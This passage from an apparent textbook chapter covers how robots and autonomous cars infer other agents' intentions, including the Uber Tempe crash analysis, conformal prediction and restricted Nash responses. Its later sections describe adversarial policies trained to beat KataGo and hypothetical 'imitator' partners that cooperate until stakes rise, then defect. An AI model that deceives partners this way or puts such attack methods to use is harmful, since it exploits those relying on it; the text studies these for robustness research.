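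In other runs, the researchers had some drivers slow as if to take the exit or leave a gap, then suddenly accelerate and go straight on. The version that considered only the most likely goal and route crashed in 2% to 3% of these runs. The full version never crashed, but allowing for less likely goals had made it up to 0.4 seconds slower in the ordinary runs. PLASTIC-Policy, the soccer method, also considers only the most likely case when it follows the policy for the most probable team, though the worst result of a wrong guess in soccer is a lost goal.

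These results come entirely from simulation, and the test favours IGP2 because the other vehicles chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to the one each was carrying out. IGP2 also predicts less interaction than the nested optimisation. The other drivers it simulates keep their distance from a vehicle in front, so they can brake for the car, but they don't change their destination or decide to close a gap in response to it.

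*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes two later systems from the same group. GOFI also infers whether objects are hidden from the car. GRIT recognises goals with decision trees, which are fast and can be formally verified. The group tested GRIT on recorded traffic from four urban locations.

### When both drivers are learning

All these methods assume the other driver already knows what the car wants or doesn't need to know. But when two autonomous cars meet, each may be trying to work out the other's intentions at the same time. Soltanian and Zhang (2026) show how this can mislead both cars in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*.

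Let $\theta$ be the weight a car gives to keeping its distance, so that a low $\theta$ means an aggressive car. Suppose car B's speed at a junction, in metres per second, is

$$10 - \theta_B + 0.5 \times (\text{B's estimate of } \theta_A).$$

B drives faster if it thinks A is cautious. A higher $\theta$ means a more cautious driver. The true values are $\theta_A = 6$ and $\theta_B = 4$, but B thinks $\theta_A = 2$, so it drives at 7. If A assumes that B knows $\theta_A$, A solves $10 - \theta_B + 3 = 7$ and concludes that $\theta_B = 6$. A then thinks B is more cautious than it is, and may pull out in front of B. If A takes into account that B thinks $\theta_A = 2$, A solves $10 - \theta_B + 1 = 7$ and correctly concludes that $\theta_B = 4$.

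The usual way for car $i$ to update its estimate of car $j$ makes this mistake:

$$\hat\theta_j \leftarrow \hat\theta_j - \alpha\big(\pi_j(s; \hat\theta_j, \theta_i) - a_j\big)\nabla\pi_j(s; \hat\theta_j, \theta_i).$$

Here $a_j$ is what $j$ did in situation $s$, and $\pi_j$ is what $i$ expected it to do. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how that expectation would change with $\hat\theta_j$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The error lies in using $\theta_i$, the true value for car $i$, which $j$ doesn't know. Soltanian and Zhang's method, N-PACE, replaces it with $\hat\theta_i$, $i$'s reconstruction of what $j$ currently believes about $i$. Car $i$ knows $j$'s learning rule and sees the same actions as $j$, so it can simulate $j$'s learning and track that belief.

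Soltanian and Zhang prove that N-PACE's estimates converge if $\alpha$ is small enough, for a class of games in which each car's policy is linear in its own $\theta$. The usual method may fail to converge whatever the value of $\alpha$, because each car's error affects the other's estimate.

N-PACE can also make a car easier to understand. It adds a term $\eta(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2$ to the car's cost function, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the other car's estimate of $\theta_i$ after its next update. The car then favours actions that correct errors in the other car's estimate. For example, an aggressive car that has been estimated to be cautious might accelerate early to make its intention obvious.

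Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 encounters between two cars at an intersection, with randomly chosen values of $\theta$:

| Method used by both cars | Collisions | Average time to cross (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's $\theta$ | 0 | 1.497 |
| Each assumes the other knows its $\theta$ | 13 | 1.593 |
| Each prepares for the worst possible $\theta$ | 2 | 1.651 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 |
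| N-PACE with signalling ($\eta = 1$) | 0 | 1.499 |

Signalling made the cars almost as fast as if they had known each other's values, although they accelerated and braked harder. The collision counts are less informative, because no collisions in 300 runs could still mean a true rate of up to about 1%, which would be intolerable on a road. Cars that prepared for the worst value of $\theta$ still crashed twice, so caution about the other car's intentions did not guarantee safety.

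A bigger limitation is that both cars used the same method, as in self-play, and each knew how the other learned. Soltanian and Zhang tested the method with this knowledge partly wrong, in a simulated lane merge. N-PACE still found the right values when a car's guess about the other's initial belief was off by up to 70%, but it began to fail with larger errors. These tests changed only the numbers in the learning rule, not the rule itself. Two manufacturers could share the rules their cars use, but a car has no way to look up how a human driver learns.

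### Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxi companies publish little about how their cars settle who goes first, so most of the public evidence is crash counts. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the researchers estimated for human drivers over the same distance. Drivers often negotiate right of way at intersections, so this result is encouraging, even though the researchers work for the company. But a car that gave way to everybody would also have few of these crashes, and it would hold up the traffic behind it.

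When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and a surge of these requests caused delays. A frozen robot also holds up the drivers behind it, but it stops because its planner finds no safe path, whereas these cars were waiting for an answer.

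## When the true intention is not among the hypotheses

A robot that infers goals from a list can't recognise a goal that is missing from it. On 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car's software listed no goal for a pedestrian crossing in such a place. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data.

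### The Tempe collision

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash. To predict where an object would go, it first assigned the object to a class, and the class determined the likely goals:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane.
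- An unknown object, classed as "other", got no goal. The system treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The system might still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it continuously classed the object as a pedestrian.

The system combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, which would normally show which way the object was moving. But whenever the object's class changed, the system stopped using those positions and in effect treated the woman as a new object.

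| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
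| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

The system never classed her as a pedestrian. When it kept her in one class long enough to detect her movement, it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could.

The system then delayed braking. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the second, the system still could not avoid a crash within the limits,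 so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first classed the woman as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when it first predicted a collision. A correct prediction at the earlier moment could have left the car just enough room to stop.

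Poor prediction was one of several causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. The Board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

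Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber could easily have foreseen the missing goal, since it trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers and they told investigators that they met them routinely. After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk to the possible goals and made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and braked in time. These changes add one missing goal, but other people may still act on goals that are not on the list.

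### Why a list cannot show what is missing from it

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other. Suppose a robot in a hall thinks that a person is equally likely to be heading for door A or door B, but the person is walking to a window. The observed steps have a probability of 0.001 if the goal is A and 0.0001 if it is B. The robot's belief in A becomes $0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001)$, or about 0.91. Both goals explain the steps badly, but rescaling the beliefs to add up to 1 discards that information and leaves the robot confident in A.

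A robot that is wrongly sure a person is walking to door A may move straight into their path. One solution is to add a hypothesis that means "something else", but Bayes' rule can't update it unless it gives a probability to every action. The noisily rational model already provides such a hypothesis, because when its coefficient $\beta$ is close to 0, all actions are about equally likely, whatever the goal.

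### Beta as confidence in the model

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this property to make a small drone more careful when its model poorly predicts the movements of a person walking nearby. Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as how rational the person is, but the paper interprets it as how well the robot's model currently explains what the person is doing. Someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but the drone's model can't explain the detour if it doesn't include the spill.

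The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. The noisily rational formula gives $P(u \mid x; \beta, g)$, the probability of step $u$ from position $x$ if the goal is $g$. The value of a step is minus the distance to the goal by way of that step, so steps in the wrong direction are worth less.

For example, suppose a person can take three actions, worth 0, −1 and −2. The robot considers two values of $\beta$. It gives a probability of 0.9 to $\beta = 5$, which means that its model is good, and 0.1 to $\beta = 0.1$, which means that its model is nearly useless. The person then takes the worst action. At $\beta = 5$ this action has a probability of about 0.000045, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it has a probability of about 0.30. The new probability of $\beta = 5$ is

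$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.000045}{0.9 \times 0.000045 + 0.1 \times 0.30} \approx 0.001.$$

One surprising action has destroyed nearly all of the robot's confidence, and its forecast of the next action changes accordingly:

| Action | Forecast before the surprise | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Worth −1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Worth −2 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Confidence returns more slowly. In this example, the person would have to take the best action seven times in a row before $\beta = 5$ became the more likely value again. The real system also evens out its beliefs slightly between updates, so old observations gradually lose influence.

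When there are several possible goals, the robot can update its beliefs about the goal and $\beta$ together. If the person walks towards something that isn't one of those goals, none of them explains the person's steps well, and the robot assigns more probability to low values of $\beta$. The robot still doesn't know where the person is going, but its forecast becomes less certain.

### From a forecast to a flight path

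The drone has to know where the person might be several seconds ahead. For each value of $\beta$, it starts from the person's current position and works out the probability of each position one step later. It repeats this from each of those positions to get the step after that, and so on:

$$P(x^{\tau+1} \mid \beta) = \sum_{x^\tau} P(x^\tau \mid \beta) \sum_{u \,:\, f(x^\tau, u) = x^{\tau+1}} P(u \mid x^\tau; \beta, g).$$

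The function $f$ gives the position that follows from taking step $u$ at $x^\tau$. The drone then averages the results over $\beta$, weighted by its beliefs about $\beta$. Small changes in confidence add up over several steps. If the three actions above have the same values at every step, the probability that the person takes the best action in all of the next three steps falls from 0.89 before the surprise to 0.05 after it.

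The drone's own movement is uncertain too. Its planner treats it as a point that can change speed instantly, but a real drone has inertia and the air can push it off course. The FaSTrack method calculates in advance a box around the planned position that will contain the real drone as long as disturbances stay within a known limit. Fisac and colleagues want the drone to stay out of a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the box is 0.2 metres wide, the planner must keep the person outside a 0.5-metre square around the planned position.

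For each point on a possible route, the drone adds up the forecast probability that the person will be inside the enlarged square at that moment. It rejects any point where the total is above 1%. As the person moves, the drone updates the forecast and plans again.

This rule doesn't keep the risk of the whole flight below 1%. If ten points on a route each have a collision risk of 0.9%, they all pass, but the risk for the whole route could be anything from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is optimistic, but argue that the risks at different moments overlap because people move continuously, and that the drone will change its plan if the risk rises.

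A limit on the probability at each point can also fail when the forecast is very wide. A person who is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10 by 10 metre hall has only a 0.25% probability of being in any given half-metre square. If the limit is higher than that, a drone with no information about the person's position would treat every square as safe.

### What the drone tests showed

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations, then replayed them while a simulated drone flew to its own goal. They compared the adaptive method with two methods that kept the confidence fixed, one at $\beta = 10$ and one at $\beta = 0.05$.

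When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three drones did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people visited two goals on the list and then returned to the start, which was not on it, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

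These results support the basic idea, because the adaptive drone saved time without giving up safety. The low-confidence drone should have been the most cautious, but it came closer to people than the adaptive one in the coffee test. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### What the guarantee rests on

The planner assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone. This was true in the main tests because they used recorded walks, which couldn't change. Fisac and colleagues say that the assumption suits light drones that people expect to keep out of their way, and that people who do avoid the drone will make its flight safer. But people can also react in unhelpful ways, such as stopping to look at the drone or stepping to the same side.

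The model of movement is just as important. It covers only people who stand still or walk at about 1 metre per second, not someone who runs. The drone in the planning example can fly at only 0.25 metres per second in each direction, so it can't escape at the last moment. The tests also used motion-capture cameras, which most robots don't have, to record each person's position about 235 times a second.

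A less obvious problem is that the model represents low confidence ($\beta$ close to 0) as a person picking a new direction at random at every step. After 16 steps of 25 centimetres, such a person is typically about 1 metre from where they started, while somebody walking straight to an unlisted destination is 4 metres away. The drone's most cautious forecast therefore gives very little probability to the straight walk, even though it is a common kind of surprise. The drone corrects this only as it sees the person move and starts a new forecast from each new position.

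*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extends the method to several drones and people. It also makes explicit that, in general, there is no guarantee of avoiding collisions unless people's actual paths stay within the range the robot predicts.

### The cost of a wide forecast

A wide forecast leaves the robot less room to move. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. Their program samples 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. It can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people and more possible goals, it made 11 updates a second, slightly more than the planner needed.

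Even with faster forecasts, the robot was too cautious because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone who was standing still on camera. The robot could then move around the group at an average of 0.7 metres per second, but it would be slower to anticipate a stationary person setting off.

They also tolerated more risk than Fisac and colleagues, because their planner penalised a position only when the probability of a collision reached 10%. Where forecasts for several people overlapped, the planner used the highest single probability. If three people each have an 8% probability of being in the same spot, it treats the risk as 8%, although the probability that at least one of them will be there is about 22% if they move independently.

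Lu and colleagues observed some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot.

### Planning for everything a person could do

A robot can avoid relying on intentions by staying away from every position a person could physically reach. Researchers call these positions the *forward reachable set*. If a person can walk at up to 1 metre per second in any direction, the set after $t$ seconds is a disc with a radius of $t$ metres. The robot still needs to know the person's maximum speed.

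This guarantee is much stronger than one based on a forecast, but it leaves little space to move. In Fisac and colleagues' example, the drone's room is 3.66 metres on each side. Within two seconds, a person in the middle could reach everywhere except the corners, so a drone that avoided the whole set could hardly move.

Bansal, Bajcsy and Ratner (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, seek a compromise by calculating which combinations of the person's position and the robot's belief could arise. The resulting set therefore depends on what the robot has learned about the person. In simulations and on a real robot, this method allowed safe planning despite an inaccurate model of the person, with less caution than the full reachable set requires.

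Reachable sets take a long time to compute, so a robot can't normally recalculate them each time its confidence changes. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) train a neural network in advance to provide the set for any range of steering and acceleration. While driving, the car looks up the set for the current range, which takes about 0.004 seconds. A separate predictor estimates what another driver will do. When the driver does something the predictor gave a low probability, the car's confidence falls, the range widens and the set grows.

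They tested this in two simulated encounters based on recorded traffic. In one, a stationary driver began a U-turn from the far right lane while the automated car approached at 21 metres per second. With its confidence fixed, the car detected the danger 10 metres before the stop line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. With adjustable confidence, it detected the danger 52 metres before the line and stopped comfortably. In the other encounter, a driver entered the junction without yielding, and the corresponding distances were 6 and 48 metres.

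Two encounters don't establish how safe the method is in general, especially since Nakamura and Bansal chose unusual situations where they expected the predictor to fail and adjusted the minimum confidence by hand to suit both. The sets also leave out much of what a driver could do. At full confidence, they include only the middle 7.5% of the predicted probability for each control. At the lowest confidence, the range is nearly six times as wide but still includes only about 41% of the probability under the original prediction. The car assumes that the driver could hold any control in this range for three seconds, which makes the sets larger but doesn't make them worst-case sets.

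### Calibrated prediction

Another approach is to measure how wrong a predictor usually is and leave enough room for errors of that size. *Conformal prediction* does this with records of earlier behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain the standard method, which for pedestrians works like this:

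1. Record a number of walks that the predictor has not trained on, for instance 99.
2. For each walk, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
4. Draw a tube with a radius of 0.6 metres around each new prediction, and plan to stay clear of it.

If the new walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. In general, for $N$ recorded walks and an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, the radius is the $k$th smallest recorded error, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

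The method does not require anyone to list the walkers' goals or assume that the walkers are rational. A bad predictor only makes the tube wider. The method is therefore attractive when a list might omit the true intention, provided that people with unlisted intentions appear in the records as often as in real life.

However, the guarantee is an average over all walks and doesn't hold for each kind of situation. Suppose that 5 out of 100 pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk. A 90% tube could miss all five of their paths, contain the other 95, and still meet its guarantee. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states this limitation for a robot that uses such tubes, and adds that the guarantee covers only the objects and moments included in the calculation.

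If the method in *Predictive Semantic Safety* has no valid prediction for an object, it assumes that the object could be anywhere, whereas Uber's software assumed that an object without a goal would stay where it was. The first assumption is safer, but it leaves no clear route for the planner to choose. *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that calibration measures how uncertain a forecast is, but does not determine what a robot should do when the resulting region blocks its way.

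Calibration also becomes outdated when people's behaviour changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the possible causes, and uses a more robust form of conformal prediction to allow for such changes. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reviews *adaptive* methods, which adjust the calibration while the robot is operating. These methods can keep the failure rate close to its target over a long period, but they learn from failures, so they may adjust only after somebody has left the predicted region.

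### When the robot changes what people do

The robot's own behavior can also change how people act. Suppose a car leaves a wide gap around pedestrians, and its engineers record how people walk near it. Based on these records, the engineers reduce the gap. People then walk differently because the car drives closer to them, so the records no longer describe their behavior. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*.

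Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by changing the radius gradually. The car begins with a radius that is known to be safe, and drives with it while recording people's paths. If $r_j$ is the current radius and $q_j$ is the radius that the new records suggest, the next radius has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \geq q_j + \kappa \, |r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. The last term is therefore extra room for reactions that the car hasn't seen yet. If $q_j$ is smaller than $r_j$, the smallest radius that satisfies this condition is

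$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

For example, with $\kappa = 0.5$, if the current radius is 2 metres and the estimate from the records is 0.8 metres, the next radius is 1.2 metres. If the estimate from the next set of records is also 0.8 metres, the radius falls to about 0.93 metres.

The researchers tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car but the predictor assumes the pedestrian ignores it. The gradual method met its target of keeping the pedestrian's path inside the tube at least 90% of the time throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres. When the car recalibrated after each round without the extra room, the tube contained almost none of the paths in the early rounds. Calibrating on pedestrians who had not reacted to a car gave a radius of only about 0.54 metres, and that tube also missed nearly all the paths. These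 misses were not necessarily collisions, because the pedestrian moved away from the car.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and the gradual method reduced its radius from 8 metres to about 1. None of the methods caused a collision, even without the extra room. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained together to avoid collisions, so small changes in one drone's behaviour hardly affected them. The proof that the radius will settle requires $\kappa$ below $1/3$, but this test used 0.6, so the only evidence that it settles here is the simulation itself.

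Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also alternate between planning and recalibration in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. They plan a robot's movement, simulate how a crowd would respond, and use the simulated responses to set the margins for the next plan. This avoids experimenting on real pedestrians, but the margins are only as reliable as the simulated crowd. In simulations with two and three agents, Binny's version improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

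The gradual method needs many encounters at each radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 for each round of the pedestrian simulation, and real people would have to keep reacting in the same way while that many were recorded. The method also assumes that a small change in how the car drives changes a person's path only slightly. This is reasonable for someone who drifts a little to one side as a car approaches. But a pedestrian deciding whether to cross may wait if the car is slightly faster and step out if it is slightly slower, and a small margin can't cover both paths.

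## Partners who may not share the goal

A driver who refuses to yield still wants to avoid a crash. Other partners may not mind if the agent fails, or may even gain from it. Game theorists use the *stag hunt* to study when joint effort is worth the risk. Two hunters catch a stag if both try, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare without help. The agent's payoff comes first:

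| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts a hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability $q$, joining is worth $4q$ to the agent on average, and the hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The agent should therefore join only if $q$ is above $3/4$. Both hunters would be better off hunting the stag together, but an agent that thinks its partner is 70% likely to join should still hunt the hare.

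### A partner that is reliable until it matters

Suppose the hunters meet for six rounds and the agent considers two types of partner. A reliable partner always joins, while an imitator joins for the first five rounds but not the sixth. With the payoffs above, the imitator would lose a point by not joining, so it must want something that isn't in the table. For example, its owner might compete with the agent's owner.

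The agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that its partner is reliable. Both types are certain to join in the first five rounds, so after those rounds Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1^5}{0.9 \times 1^5 + 0.1 \times 1^5} = 0.9.$$

The agent's belief is the same as it was at the start. The agent expects $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ points from joining in the sixth round, so it joins, but if the partner is an imitator, the agent gets nothing.

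An agent that considers a longer list of types can appear to be learning to trust its partner. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the reliable type, 0.1 to the imitator and 0.3 to a partner who tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to join. After the partner has joined in five rounds, the coin-tosser's probability has fallen to about 0.01 and the reliable type's has risen to 0.85. But the imitator's has also risen, to 0.14, because joining is evidence for both types.

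If every round has the same payoffs, the agent still earns 20 points with the imitator, more than the 18 it would earn by hunting hares. An imitator does more damage if it waits for a round with higher stakes. If all payoffs in the sixth round are ten times as high, the agent still ends with 20 points, but it would have earned 45 by hunting hares.

Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that research on ad hoc teamwork had almost always assumed full cooperation, and they name one earlier exception. An attacker might secretly control a team member, and they note that an agent may have to treat an attacker differently from an unskilled partner. For example, when the last of the six rounds has the higher stakes, a clumsy partner who misses one round at random loses the agent 10 points on average, while the imitator loses it 40.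 Both fail once in six rounds, so the agent can't tell them apart by their failure rates.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose, without reporting any experiments, that researchers specify how often attackers join a team, how much the attackers differ, and how the reward should account for them.

### Trusting a model only partly

An agent that can't tell whether its model of the other player is right can still limit what it loses if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling developed a method for this, the *restricted Nash response*, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They tested it in poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

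In such a game, an agent can play its part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. This guarantees it a certain average payoff, the value of the game, against any opponent, but it takes little advantage of weak ones. A best response to a model of the opponent wins more if the model is right and may lose heavily if it is wrong. The restricted Nash response is a compromise. If $\hat\pi_2$ is the model and $u$ is the agent's expected winnings, it maximises

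$$p \, u(\pi_1, \hat\pi_2) + (1-p) \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The first term is what the agent wins if the opponent follows the model, and the second is what it wins against the most damaging opponent possible. The trust parameter $p$ weights the two terms, so $p = 0$ gives an equilibrium policy and $p = 1$ gives a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues explain $p$ with the example of a poker program whose designer has released a new version. An agent with a model of the old version might assume that the new one plays 75% of hands the same way, and guard against anything it does in the other 25%, which corresponds to $p = 0.75$. To compute the response, they add a hidden coin toss to the start of the game that decides whether the opponent must follow the model in that hand. Ordinary methods for finding equilibria can then solve the modified game.

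Rock-paper-scissors gives a small example. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the agent's model is that the opponent always plays rock. *Exposure* is how far the agent's average could fall below the value of the game, which is 0 here. Solving the formula gives three policies:

| Trust $p$ | Agent's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
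| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two-thirds of the time, otherwise rock | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

By mixing in some rock, the agent gives up a third of the possible gain and removes two-thirds of the exposure.

The exchange was also favourable in two-player Texas hold'em. Johanson and colleagues built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each. They computed an approximate best response to each model, and a restricted response with $p$ chosen to keep the exposure close to 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. These are the results for four of the seven:

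| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against eight programs | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

Each best response won the most from the program it was built for, but these four lost on average across all eight programs. Every best response built for a different program lost even to A60, which is very weak. Against A60 and A80, the restricted responses won much less than the best responses built for those programs, but their averages across all eight were positive. A program that ignored the models and played close to equilibrium averaged 56, which some restricted responses did not beat. When the agent had the right model, though,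 the restricted response won more than the near-equilibrium program did from each program in the table.

Small errors in the model also mattered less with restricted responses. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, but the best response to S1399 won only 75. With restricted responses, using the wrong model of the two reduced winnings from 111 to 105.

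Johanson and colleagues then let an adaptive player choose among four responses during a match, and tested it against two programs that other people had developed. The player won more than the near-equilibrium program did when its choices were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. This result is the most relevant to an agent dealing with unfamiliar others, although both opponents were poker programs from the same competition.

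The formula also limits a restricted response's exposure to $p/(1-p)$ times its gain. This is because an equilibrium policy, which has no exposure, is always available, so the restricted response must do at least as well on the weighted sum. The exposure can be no larger than the gain at $p = 0.5$, but up to nine times as large at $p = 0.9$. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in a small poker game. At $p = 0.5$, the exposure rarely reached a tenth of the gain, though it could exceed the gain when the opponent was already close to optimal. Exposure in the Texas hold'em tests is also approximate, because Johanson and colleagues calculated it in a simplified version of the game.

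*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) bases the choice of $p$ on the agent's confidence in its model of the opponent. An imitator can exploit any rule that raises $p$ merely because the opponent has matched the model so far, since $p$ will be highest just before the imitator changes its behaviour.

In the stag hunt, hedging in this way gives the same threshold as before. If the model predicts that the partner will join, and the worst case is that it won't, joining is worth $4p$ and hunting hares is worth 3. The agent should join if $p$ is above $3/4$ and otherwise hunt hares, and no mixture of the two does better.

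### Opponents trained to find mistakes

Exposure is a calculated worst case, and Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that an opponent can learn to find it. They trained attackers against fixed copies of capable agents in simulated contests between two robots. The attackers often won by moving in strange ways that made their victims blunder, without becoming good at the contest.

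The same approach later worked in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attackers lose to amateurs, so testing their general skill would not have revealed the danger. Their trick involves a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which the program does not recognise is in danger until it is too late. Human experts have since learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

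Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practising the known attack.** KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker found a completely different weakness.
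- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program won nearly all its games against the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker still won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power.
- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

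The first two defences worked against attacks the program had seen, but failed against new ones that a person would find only slightly different. With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself never meets an opponent that reasons differently. Go is an easier case than most partnerships, since a player knows from the start that its opponent wants it to lose. But the attackers could practise against the program's own network as often as they liked. Someone who can download an agent, or buy a robot that runs it, may be able to do the same.

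### Strangers with mixed motives

Most strangers fall somewhere between loyal teammates and attackers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, which tests learned agents in games where players' interests partly overlap. Each test combines a *substrate* (the map, objects and rules) with a *background population* of other players. The agents under test can train in the substrate without limit but never meet the background players before the test. The games have two to sixteen players, and one is a version of the stag hunt.

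*Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the score in the 2023 Melting Pot contest was the average reward of the agents under test. The rewards of the unfamiliar agents they played with didn't count, so an agent could raise its score by cooperating with those agents or by exploiting them. A high score therefore shows that an agent does well among strangers, but not that it benefits them.

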